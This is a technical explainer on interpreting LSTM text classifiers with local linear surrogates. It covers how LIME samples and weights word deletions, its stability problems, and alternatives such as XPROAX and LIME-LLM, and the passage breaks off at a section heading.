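# Explaining an LSTM classifier with a linear model that holds only in a local region

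## The LSTM classifier and its linear stand-in

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward from each item to the next. After training on labelled examples, it can sort film reviews into positive and negative, or weather records into those that precede a flood and those that don't. Its output is easy to compute but hard to explain, because it depends on hundreds of thousands of learned numbers that are applied again at every step. One approach is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the LSTM's outputs and interpret that instead. A linear model, which adds a constant to a weighted sum of input features, is a popular surrogate because each weight has a plain meaning. It will rarely match an LSTM on every input, but it may match one closely on inputs that resemble a single chosen example.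 Local surrogates rely on this possibility.

Transformers, networks that process all the words of a text at once, have mostly replaced LSTMs for text. The review *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) treats transformers as the modern approach, and *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) compares methods ranging from naive Bayes to a 397-billion-parameter language model but includes no LSTM. LSTMs are still used for time series. Google uses them for the urban flash-flood forecasts announced in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, March 2026) and for the river forecasts described in *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources* (Loike, Nearing and Cohen, 2026).

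### From a sentence to a probability

Each word first becomes a list of numbers, its embedding, written $x_t$ for the word at position $t$. The LSTM keeps two further lists, a cell state $c_t$ (the memory) and a hidden state $h_t$ (the part of the memory that the rest of the network receives). Both start at zero. In the notation of Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, every new word triggers the same six calculations:

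$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The matrices $W$ and $V$ and the constants $b$ come from training and stay fixed afterwards. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

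The forget gate $f_t$ holds one fraction for each entry of the old memory; a fraction of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of that entry. The list $g_t$ holds candidate new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the updated memory passes into the hidden state.

After the last word, at position $T$, only $h_T$ matters. A readout layer gives class $j$ the probability

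$$p_j = \frac{\exp(W_j h_T)}{\sum_k \exp(W_k h_T)}$$

where $W_j$ is a list of weights for that class. With two classes this reduces to $\sigma(w \cdot h_T)$, where $w$ is the difference between the two lists. So the readout is an ordinary logistic regression, and a simple one. The trouble is that its inputs are the entries of $h_T$, which have no names, and that every word in the sentence has had a hand in all of them.

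Murdoch and colleagues trained an LSTM on film reviews, with embeddings of 300 numbers and a hidden state of 168. By the equations above, the update alone has about 315,000 learned numbers. The longest reviews had 52 words, so computing the output for one of them applies the same update 52 times, each time using the previous result.

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the gates, except for the forget gate, which later researchers added so that the network could reset its own memory. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) tested how much each part matters by changing one at a time, across 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. None of the eight variants clearly beat the standard design, and the most critical parts were the forget gate and the $\tanh$ applied to the memory on its way out. Both are non-linear, so removing them would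 make an LSTM easier to approximate with a linear model, but it would also perform worse.

### Why the effect of a word depends on the words before it

The matrix products and additions in the update are linear, so on their own they would let each word make a separate contribution that adds to the others. Three other parts of the classifier prevent this. First, the squeezing functions $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ are nonlinear, and a given change in their input has less effect the further that input is from zero. Second, the readout applies another squeezing function. Third, the products $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, $i_t \odot g_t$ and $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ multiply quantities that each depend on the words.

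The same word, with the same embedding and learned weights, can push an LSTM's memory in opposite directions depending on the word before it. Suppose a toy cell has a single memory entry, and the word "bad" adds 2 to the input gate and −1 to the candidate, while a filler word such as "here" adds −4 to the gate and 0 to the candidate. An earlier "not" leaves a hidden state that adds 2 to the candidate, and "is" leaves one that adds nothing. After "is", the word "bad" writes $\sigma(2) \times \tanh(-1) \approx 0.88 \times (-0.76) \approx -0.67$ into the memory. After "not", it writes $\sigma(2) \times \tanh(-1+2) \approx +0.67$. The filler word writes almost nothing in either position because its gate is nearly shut.

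Murdoch and colleagues make the general version of this argument by writing each gate as a sum of contributions, one from the current word and one from the earlier context. The product $i_t \odot g_t$ then expands like $(a+b)(c+d)$, and the cross-terms $ad$ and $bc$ belong to neither the word nor the context alone. These cross-terms are interactions, which are effects of two features together that differ from the sum of their separate effects. Because $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ do not naturally split into sums, the method has to impose the split. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, therefore treats the result as an approximation that cannot give the exact impact of a particular word.

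### A classifier with one weight per word

Now compare a linear classifier on a bag of words. A bag of words records which words occur in a text and ignores their order. Let $z_j$ be 1 if word $j$ of the vocabulary occurs and 0 if it does not. The classifier computes a score and squeezes it into a probability:

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j z_j, \qquad p = \sigma(s)$$

Deleting every copy of word $j$ from a text lowers the score by exactly $w_j$, whatever the other words are, because the formula never multiplies one $z$ by another. The size of the change in probability varies a little, since $\sigma$ is steeper in the middle than at the ends, but its direction stays the same. People like these models because a list of the vocabulary sorted by weight shows the whole classifier. Murdoch and colleagues note that researchers generally treat such coefficients as a gold standard for interpretability, provided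 the model predicts well enough.

Linear models are limited because they give each word a single fixed weight. Suppose a linear classifier should call "This is bad" negative and "This is not bad" positive. Adding "not" has to raise the score, so its weight must be positive. But if it should also call "This is good" positive and "This is not good" negative, the weight of "not" must be negative. No choice of weights gets all four right. The model also ignores word order. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so they get the same score whatever the weights are.

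People work around this by adding word pairs such as "not bad" to the vocabulary as separate features. This handles neighbouring words but helps less with longer constructions. In an example from Murdoch and colleagues, "used to be my favorite" is negative, although "favorite" has a more positive weight than 93% of words in their logistic regression.

### Standing in for the LSTM near one sentence

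The contradiction above needed four sentences, two with "good" and two with "bad". Near "This is not bad", only the two with "bad" come up, so the contradiction doesn't arise. A bag-of-words model can therefore stand in for the LSTM there, even though it can't handle "not" in general as the LSTM can.

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) fitted a linear surrogate around a sentence containing "not" and "bad" that an LSTM had classified as positive. The surrogate gave both words positive weights. This is reasonable as a description of the LSTM near this sentence, because only the two words together produced the positive prediction, and removing either one removes that combination. A positive weight for "bad" would be absurd as a general claim about English.

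The numbers in this example are invented. The features are the presence of "not" and the presence of "bad". The second column gives the LSTM's positive-class probabilities for the sentence and for three perturbations of it, which are copies with words deleted. The other columns give the outputs of two linear surrogates, one fitted by least squares to all four texts and one fitted only to the first three.

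| Text | LSTM | Surrogate fitted to all four | Surrogate fitted to the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.90 |
| This is not | 0.30 | 0.525 | 0.30 |
| This is bad | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.10 |
| This is | 0.40 | 0.175 | −0.50 |

Starting from "This is", adding "not" alone lowers the LSTM's output by 0.10 and adding "bad" alone lowers it by 0.30. The LSTM outputs 0.90 for "This is not bad", whereas summing the two separate effects would give 0.00. The difference of 0.90 is the interaction between the two words.

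A surrogate's region is the set of inputs on which it is meant to match the LSTM. Here the region is either all four texts or three of them. A region can also be a set of hidden states, when the surrogate replaces the LSTM's internal update instead of its final output. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the LSTM's on a stated set of inputs. The surrogate fitted to all four texts is off by 0.225 on every probability, and if the cut-off between the classes is 0.5, it agrees with the LSTM's label on three of the four. The surrogate fitted to three texts matches the LSTM exactly on those three, which is unsurprising because a constant and two weights can fit any three such values. On the fourth text, which is outside its region, it outputs −0.50, which is not a valid probability.

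Both surrogates give positive weights to both words, as in the real case, but the sizes of the weights differ considerably. "Bad" gets 0.15 from the wider region and 0.60 from the narrower one, so a reported weight is incomplete without its region.

Task accuracy, unlike fidelity, is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true label. Suppose the person who wrote "This is not bad" was being sarcastic and gave the film one star. The LSTM's "positive" is then wrong, and a surrogate that also outputs "positive" has perfect fidelity and zero accuracy on this sentence. That is the right outcome for an explanation of the LSTM, because a surrogate that output "negative" would hide the LSTM's error.

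Coverage is the share of inputs to which an explanation applies, or to which a user believes it applies. These two shares can differ greatly. Few reviews contain "not bad", so a positive weight for "bad" applies to few reviews. But a user who sees that weight on a chart that doesn't mention the region might apply it to every review containing "bad".

### Global and local surrogates

The idea of fitting a simple model to a network's outputs is older than the local version of it. In 1996 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built global surrogates: one simple model meant to match the network on all inputs. Theirs were decision trees, which classify an input by a chain of yes-or-no tests. Their algorithm, TREPAN, treats the trained network as an oracle. It generates inputs, records the class the network assigns to each, and grows a tree to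 reproduce those classes, up to a limit of 15 tests in their experiments. At each step it expands the node with the largest value of

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at that node. It therefore adds detail where the tree disagrees with the network on many inputs, and leaves rare disagreements for later.

Craven and Shavlik also reported fidelity and accuracy separately. On a heart-disease data set, their tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases and gave the true label on 81.8%. On a DNA data set, accuracy was higher than agreement, at 87.6% compared with 85.7%. These are good results for such small trees, but the networks had a single hidden layer and no more than 64 input features. A text classifier handles thousands of words, and Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a vocabulary this large prevents any short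 rule list or tree from classifying sentiment accurately, even without the added difficulty of negation. They don't test this claim, but it is probably close to right.

A local surrogate approximates the network only near one input. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) described an early form of the idea in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They explained a prediction at a point $x_0$ by the gradient of the class probability, $\nabla p(x)$ at $x = x_0$, which gives how fast the probability rises or falls as each feature increases. The components of the gradient are the weights of the best linear approximation at that point. They stated that the gradient explains the label the model gives, even where the model's error is large.

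Their best argument for local explanations is an example from chemistry. They trained a classifier to predict which compounds cause mutations, then computed a gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds. An epoxide group, a small ring containing oxygen, generally raised the predicted risk. It had almost no effect in steroids, which matches what toxicologists already knew. A single global weight for epoxides would average over all the compounds and hide this exception.

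Gradient explanations shrink towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident, because the slope of $\sigma$ at probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Baehrens and colleagues discuss the extreme case, where the gradient is exactly zero. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) reviews a further problem with deep networks, that their gradients can fluctuate much faster than their output. Text also can't change by the small steps that a gradient describes, since a sentence either contains "bad" or doesn't.

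Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaced the infinitely small step with whole-word deletions. Their method, LIME, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on perturbations of one input, giving nearer perturbations more weight. The features record only whether each word of the original text is still present, so the linear model can assign weights to words even when the classifier works on embeddings. They required local fidelity, meaning agreement with the classifier in the vicinity of the input. They pointed out that this does not imply agreement elsewhere, since a word that matters in one text may be irrelevant across the data set, and vice versa. Vicinity is hard to define for sentences, however. LIME requires a measure of distance between texts and a width beyond which perturbations hardly count, and someone has to choose both because the LSTM does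 not provide them.

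## How the local linear model is fitted

LIME fits its linear model using nothing from the LSTM except its outputs for shortened versions of a text. An example text is the review "The plot is not bad but the ending is slow", which has ten words but only eight distinct ones because "the" and "is" both occur twice.

### Deleting words and querying the LSTM

LIME represents the review as a list of eight ones, one for each distinct word. To make a perturbation, it changes some ones to zeros and deletes every copy of the corresponding words. Zeros for "is" and "slow" give "The plot not bad but the ending". The LSTM receives the shortened text, with the remaining words in their original order, and the linear model will receive the list of zeros and ones.

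*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the published code chooses which words to delete. The code draws a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, the number of distinct words, and then deletes a random set of $s$ words. Every value of $s$ is equally likely, so about one in eight perturbations of this review deletes a single word, and about one in eight deletes every word. If the code tossed a coin for each word instead, most perturbations would delete about half the words.

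The default is 5,000 perturbations. Eight words can be deleted in only 255 different ways, so most of these deletions come up many times. A review with 30 distinct words allows more than a billion, so 5,000 perturbations cover very few of them. The LSTM processes every perturbation and returns a probability for the class the user wants to explain. This step usually takes the most time. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but around ten minutes for a large image network.

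### Weighting the perturbations

Some perturbations are much closer to the original than others, so LIME gives each one a locality weight. The distance it uses for text is the cosine distance between the perturbation's zeros and ones and the original list of ones. If a perturbation keeps $k$ of the $d$ words, this distance simplifies to one minus the square root of the share kept, and the weight follows from it:

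$$D = 1 - \sqrt{k/d}, \qquad \pi = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The width $\nu$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Its default is 0.25, although the code shows 25 because it multiplies distances by 100. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the kernel as $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, which is the same curve with $\sigma^2 = 2\nu^2$.

Suppose a perturbation keeps four of the eight words. The square root of 0.5 is about 0.707, so $D$ is about 0.293 and $D^2$ about 0.086. Dividing by $2 \times 0.25^2 = 0.125$ gives 0.686, and $\exp(-0.686)$ is about 0.50. The same calculation for other deletions gives:

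| Words kept, out of 8 | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.065 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.293 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.646 | 0.04 |

The weighting treats even heavily cut reviews as fairly near the original. A review that has lost half its words still gets half the weight of the intact one. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the weight depends only on how many words are missing. Deleting "but" and deleting "not" therefore produce equally near neighbours, even though only deleting "not" reverses the reviewer's opinion of the plot.

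When Chen and Ji (2019) applied LIME to an LSTM in *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*, they used a different distance, which compares the LSTM's internal representations of two texts. Texts are near each other if the LSTM represents them similarly, which is arguably what a user wants to know, but the method then needs access to those representations as well as the outputs.

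### Choosing the words and fitting their weights

LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \big(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f(z_i)$ is the LSTM's probability for perturbation $i$ and $g(z_i)$ is the linear model's output for the same perturbation. The sum is a squared error in which near perturbations count for more. The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if at most $K$ words have non-zero weights, and to infinity otherwise, so $K$ is a hard limit on the length of the explanation.

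Finding the best $K$ words exactly would mean trying every combination, and there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 words from 30. LIME uses a two-stage shortcut. It starts with the Lasso, a regression that minimises the squared error plus $\lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the weight of word $j$. When $\lambda$ is large, every weight is zero. As $\lambda$ falls, words enter the model, usually one at a time. According to *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021), the word most correlated with the outputs enters first, and its weight grows until another word is equally correlated with the remaining error. Then both weights grow together until a third word reaches the same correlation, and so on. LIME stops once it has $K$ words.

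The Lasso's penalty shrinks the weights, so LIME keeps the chosen words but throws their Lasso weights away. It refits them by weighted least squares, which has an exact solution:

$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W y$$

Each row of $Z$ holds a 1 for the constant, followed by the zeros and ones of one perturbation. $W$ has the locality weights on its diagonal, and $y$ lists the LSTM's probabilities. The default code adds a small ridge penalty, $\lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$ with $\lambda = 1$, which *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) also describes. With 5,000 perturbations and a few dozen words, the penalty has little effect, and Mardaoui and Garreau set it to zero in their analysis.

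The invented example "This is not bad" shows the effect of the locality weights. At the default width, the full sentence gets a weight of 1, the versions without "bad" or without "not" get 0.87 each, and "This is" gets 0.50. If each of the four texts occurs once, the weighted fit gives "not" a coefficient of 0.43 and "bad" one of 0.23. These are much closer to the 0.35 and 0.15 from counting all four texts equally (the wide region) than to the 0.80 and 0.60 from leaving out "This is" (the narrow region). The fitted model also outputs 0.73 for the full sentence, where the LSTM outputs 0.90. The method does not require the two models to match on the text being explained.

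Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the classifier on the perturbed inputs and showing the result to the user. Every list of word weights should include this measure.

### What the coefficients converge to

Since the deletions are random, the coefficients are estimates. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what they estimate. They proved that, for any classifier with bounded output, the coefficients settle around a fixed list of numbers as the perturbations increase. This limit depends on the classifier, the text and the width. The exact formula is long, but for a large width it simplifies. Up to a constant factor and terms that shrink as the text gets longer, the limit for word $j$ is

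$$\beta_j \approx \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{word } j \text{ kept}] - \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{word } k \text{ kept}]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random deletions. A word gets a high weight if the classifier's average output is higher when that word is kept than when a typical other word is kept. Most of the shortened versions of the review lack several other words too, so the weight doesn't measure the effect of removing one word from the intact review.

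If a classifier outputs 1 when a given word is present and 0 when it is absent, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and all others 0. If the classifier outputs 1 only when "not" and "bad" are both present, the formulas give each of the two words a weight of about 0.5 and everything else close to zero, provided the text is long and the width is large. The list then contains the right words, but it would look much the same for a classifier in which each word added 0.5 by itself. In the limit, the explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. The explanation of the average output of five LSTMs is therefore the average of their five explanations, apart from sampling noise.

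Another check used a linear classifier on TF-IDF features, the case where the right answer is easiest to state. TF-IDF scores a word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is elsewhere. LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the classifier's weight for that word and the word's TF-IDF score, so LIME ranks the words correctly but makes the coefficients too large. The extra factor arises because deleting words changes the TF-IDF scores of those that remain.

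Mardaoui and Garreau state their theorem for classifiers that receive TF-IDF scores, which ignore word order. The argument for convergence should still hold for an LSTM, because each choice of deletions leaves exactly one shortened text, which gives exactly one LSTM output between 0 and 1. However, the number of perturbations that the theorem requires grows with $e^{10/\nu^2}$, a factor that exceeds $10^{69}$ at the default width. The theorem therefore establishes that the coefficients converge, but it is not evidence that 5,000 perturbations are enough. Better evidence comes from their experiments on simple classifiers, where 100 runs with default settings gave coefficients close to the predicted values for reviews of 29 and 35 distinct words.

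The limit changes with the width. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

### The gradient, for those with access to the network

Someone who has the LSTM's weights can instead use the gradient, which software computes by working backwards through the network, without sampling. LIME requires only the classifier's output probabilities for the texts submitted to it, so it also works on a classifier that a company offers online without releasing the weights.

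*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) showed that the two approaches solve the same kind of fitting problem with different perturbations. If the perturbations add small random noise to the raw input and all count equally, the fitted weights are those of SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, the weights approach the gradient. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found another link in the version of LIME for numerical tables. When the classifier is itself linear, LIME's average coefficients are proportional to the classifier's partial derivatives.

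For an LSTM on text, however, the difference in perturbations matters a lot. LIME's perturbations at least consist of words, while the gradient describes tiny changes to a word's embedding that no real text can contain. The gradient also gives many slopes for each word (300 in the film-review network), which someone still has to combine into a single score.

### A recovery test on simpler classifiers

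Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the words that a classifier uses. They needed classifiers for which these words were already known, so they trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most 10 words for any prediction. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and held back 400 of each for testing. LIME drew 15,000 perturbations for each test review and returned 10 words. On average, these included over 90% of the words that the classifier had used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

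Decision trees are a meaningful test because they can contain interactions between words. A simpler method, which removed the most influential word and then the next, did much worse than LIME on trees because removing one word often left a tree's output unchanged. LIME avoids this problem by deleting several words at once. A gradient method also did poorly, but it first had to build a smooth approximation of the classifier, so its low score is weak evidence about gradients computed directly from a network.

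Still, these classifiers all worked on bags of words, so, unlike an LSTM, their outputs could not depend on word order. The test also measured only recall, the share of the right words that appeared on the list, and not whether their weights had the right sign or size. Repeating the test on an LSTM would be hard, because an LSTM doesn't come with a known set of 10 words that it used.

### Different random samples, different explanations

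LIME can choose different words when it is run twice on the same text and classifier. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran it 100 times on individual newsgroup posts. For one post about cryptography, LIME chose the same three words, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", every time. On a task that separated Christian from atheist posts, the six chosen words could differ between runs, and many of the words it chose often were uninformative.

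Zhou and colleagues measured the effect more precisely on a medical data set with numerical features. They explained one prediction of a random forest 100 times, with 1,000 perturbations and five selected features per run. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied between runs.

The Lasso stage is partly to blame. It picks the feature with the highest correlation at each step, and if two features are nearly tied, sampling noise decides which one wins. Zhou and colleagues therefore test at each step whether the gap between the top two is larger than the noise. If it isn't, their method increases the number of perturbations from $n$ to

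$$n' = n \left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

where $Z_p$ is the observed gap in units of its noise and $Z_\alpha$ is the gap required. If the observed value is 1.0 and the requirement is 1.645, then 1,000 perturbations become about 2,700. When two features matter equally, no number is large enough, so the method also needs an upper limit.

Text classifiers show the same problem. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) compared LIME's explanations at the default of 5,000 perturbations with those at other settings between 1,000 and 7,000, using three transformers but no LSTM. The average similarity to the default explanation was 71.5% on IMDB film reviews, and 82.0% and 84.0% on two other data sets. Explanations were less stable for longer texts, as one would expect, since the same number of perturbations has to cover many more possible deletions.

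Tan and colleagues give another cause, which applies much more to images than to text. LIME divides an image into patches and, at its default width, gives a perturbation that removes 10 of 20 patches a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Removing even one patch reduces the weight to about $10^{-7}$. Almost every perturbation therefore has negligible weight, and the ridge penalty dominates and shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Two runs with 16,384 perturbations each gave lists whose overlap was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The text version avoids most of this problem because a perturbation that removes half the words still has a weight of 0.50, and in a text of 20 distinct words, one perturbation in 20 removes only a single word.

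Running LIME again with a different random seed can reveal instability. More perturbations will reduce it, but they won't make a linear model fit the LSTM any better.

### Deletion and the region it creates

Even a perfectly stable explanation would describe the LSTM only on texts made by deleting words. The LSTM's outputs on these texts determine the linear model's weights, but some of the texts are fragments a reviewer would not write, such as "The plot not bad but the ending." The LSTM learned from complete reviews, so training did little to directly constrain its outputs on such fragments.

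Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021), in *XPROAX*, applied LIME to a network with a central LSTM layer, trained on restaurant reviews. The network was almost certain that "great food." was positive and just as certain that "bad food." was negative, but LIME gave "great" a weight of 0.70 and "bad" only 0.04. They suggest that a text this short yields too few different perturbations for a good fit. Another possible explanation is that the network classifies "food." alone as negative, which is probably the case if removing "great" lowers the positive probability by about 0.7. Deleting "bad" would then change very little, and 0.04 would accurately measure the effect of deleting it. The problem would be that LIME compares the review with "food.", a text that hardly anyone submits as a review.

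One possible remedy is to train the LSTM on texts with missing words. Chen and Ji deleted sentiment words from training sentences and gave the results a separate label. The share of cases where the sentiment of LIME's chosen words matched the LSTM's prediction rose from 0.64 to 0.66, from 0.64 to 0.65 and from 0.78 to 0.81 on three data sets, while the LSTM's accuracy stayed the same. The extra examples made shortened sentences familiar to the LSTM, but they also taught it directly to rely on sentiment words, and either effect could explain the small gains. The score measures how sensible the chosen words look, so it can't show that the surrogate matched the LSTM more closely.

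Another option is to delete whole sentences instead of single tokens. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) takes this approach, arguing that removing single tokens corrupts the syntax and shifts the text away from what models normally process. This is reasonable for long passages, but a one-sentence review would have only one feature, which is either present or absent.

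A third approach replaces words instead of removing them. Burger and colleagues restrict replacements to words with the same part of speech and a similar embedding, which usually keeps the sentence grammatical. They use the replacements to attack LIME, not to fit its linear model. In one example, they changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently", edits that readers would hardly notice. The symptom "joint pain" fell from the top three words to eleventh place, although the predicted disease stayed the same. They report no fidelity for a surrogate fitted to such replacements, so their results don't show whether replacing words works better than deleting them.

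Replacement also changes what a weight means. Under deletion, the weight of "bad" compares "bad" with nothing. If the replacement is "poor", the weight compares "bad" with "poor", and it may be close to zero because the LSTM gives similar outputs for both. If the replacement is "good", then "not bad" becomes "not good", and "bad" may get a large positive weight. All three weights can be accurate because they describe the LSTM on different regions. The choice of perturbations therefore determines the region, even before a width is set.

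### Neighbours from a text generator

XPROAX creates complete new sentences using an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a short list of numbers (here 128) and can turn such a list back into text. Similar sentences get similar lists, so a list partway between those of two sentences usually decodes to a text in between the two.

XPROAX first picks the 25 real texts nearest to the input among those to which the classifier gives the opposite label. It takes random pairs of these texts and generates points between them to add variety. It then moves in steps towards the input from each new point that still has the opposite label, and decodes the points along the way. The closest texts with the opposite label become the starting points for the next round. When the rounds stop producing closer texts, XPROAX keeps the nearest texts of both labels and fits a linear model to their bags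 of words.

The test network with the LSTM layer classified restaurant reviews and the titles of Amazon product reviews, which averaged under nine words. Cai and colleagues used the explanation to edit each text, removing words that supported the prediction and inserting words that opposed it. On the restaurant reviews, the network's confidence fell by an average of 0.825 with XPROAX and 0.564 with LIME. On the Amazon titles, it fell by 0.665 with XPROAX and 0.424 with LIME. The comparison favours XPROAX, as Cai and colleagues partly admit, because XPROAX could insert opposing words from its generated neighbours at suitable positions, while LIME could only reinsert words from the original text at random positions.

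Their later work offers a more direct measure. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, renamed the generator method XPROA and added XPROB, which needs no autoencoder. XPROB takes real texts with the opposite label and inserts words from the input one by one, wherever they fit best between the neighbouring words. For both methods and for LIME, the paper reports $R^2$, the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and the share of labels on which the two agree. These are the results for the networks with an LSTM layer:

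| Texts | Method | $R^2$ | Labels that agree | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | LIME | 0.757 | 95.4% | 0.02 |
| Restaurant reviews | XPROA | 0.864 | 95.8% | 4.32 |
| Restaurant reviews | XPROB | 0.798 | 92.7% | 0.79 |
| Amazon titles | LIME | 0.880 | 89.6% | 0.02 |
| Amazon titles | XPROA | 0.912 | 93.8% | 4.55 |
| Amazon titles | XPROB | 0.871 | 90.3% | 0.81 |

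XPROA has the best $R^2$ on both data sets, but its advantage is smaller than it seems. Each method appears to be scored on the neighbours it generated. The paper attributes another method's perfect agreement to a decision tree deep enough to separate any given samples, which makes sense only if the tree was scored on the samples it was fitted to. If each method was scored on its own neighbours, the $R^2$ values for LIME and XPROA come from different samples and aren't directly comparable. XPROA's linear model also has weights for words that don't occur in the input, and extra features raise $R^2$ on the data used for fitting even when they are useless.

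The extra words can help explain the network's mistakes, though. For the review "the desserts were very bland.", XPROA's explanation listed "sausage" among the important words. One of the review's generated neighbours praised the sausage, and the network had wrongly classified it as negative. "Sausage" was rare in the training data and more than four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. LIME couldn't have revealed this, because it can only delete words already in the text.

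Realistic neighbours don't guarantee stable explanations either. Cai and colleagues put each of 200 adjective-noun pairs into five similar phrases, such as "Very bad soup" and "The soup is bad". The network's outputs hardly changed across the five phrases, but the adjective's weight varied by 0.109 on average with LIME, 0.148 with XPROA and 0.082 with XPROB. They also found that XPROA's results depend heavily on which autoencoder it uses, and the autoencoder is itself an opaque network.

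### Filling the gaps with a language model

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) keeps LIME's zeros and ones but uses a large language model to replace the words marked 0. For each pattern of zeros and ones, the model writes one text, which must preserve every word marked 1 exactly and have something new for each word marked 0. Half of the 20 texts should keep the classifier's label, and the other half should change it. For the texts that should change it, the instructions forbid synonyms of important words, because language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" when "great" is needed.

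The strict link between patterns and texts addresses a weakness of free paraphrasing. If a paraphrase changes the vocabulary, grammar and tone all at once, a linear model can't separate their effects on the output. Fluent neighbours alone are evidently not enough, since an earlier method that used free paraphrases scored 0.439 on film-review sentences, compared with 0.510 for ordinary LIME and 0.681 for LIME-LLM in the same tests.

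These scores measure how well the word weights rank the words that human annotators marked as important; a random ranking would score 0.5. They don't measure fidelity in the sense used so far, because an explanation could score well by highlighting sensible words that the classifier ignored. The tests covered only BERT classifiers, which are transformers, and 150 texts, all classified correctly. The paper reports no $R^2$ for the surrogate and no results for a recurrent network.

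LIME's scores in the comparison are also suspiciously low. It scored 0.336 on hateful and offensive posts and 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences, while LIME-LLM scored 0.627 and 0.598. Broken perturbations should push a ranking's score towards 0.5, not far below it. Reversing LIME's rankings would have given 0.664 and 0.745, higher than LIME-LLM on both. A systematic error, perhaps a mistaken sign or an unsuitable setting, seems more likely than noise. Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default width as 0.75, while Mardaoui and Garreau found that the code for text uses 25.

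Twenty texts are very few for fitting a linear model. If a sentence has more than 20 distinct words, the model has more weights than texts, so the penalty partly determines the weights. The method also tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, which favours those words in the explanation. A fairer test for an LSTM would fit surrogates to deleted, replaced and generated neighbours, then score them all on the same realistic sentences, not used to fit any of them.

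## How the size of the region trades fidelity against reach

A surrogate for "This is not bad" could cover every text anyone might submit, or only the sentence itself and a few close variants. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe this choice as a trade-off between simplicity, fidelity and coverage. If the surrogate must be linear, only fidelity and coverage can change, and raising one usually lowers the other. They point out that an accurate, simple model is easy to find for a very small region but would probably be of little use.

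They illustrated this with a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. They drew 2,000 points from a circle around one input, fitted a logistic regression to the network's labels, and repeated this with smaller circles. As the circle shrank, the regression's agreement with the network rose and then levelled off, and the weight of one feature changed from positive to negative.

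As the region shrinks, the linear model's fidelity rises and its reach falls. How quickly each changes depends on whether the perturbations are small changes to the embeddings or deletions of whole words.

### Small changes to the embeddings

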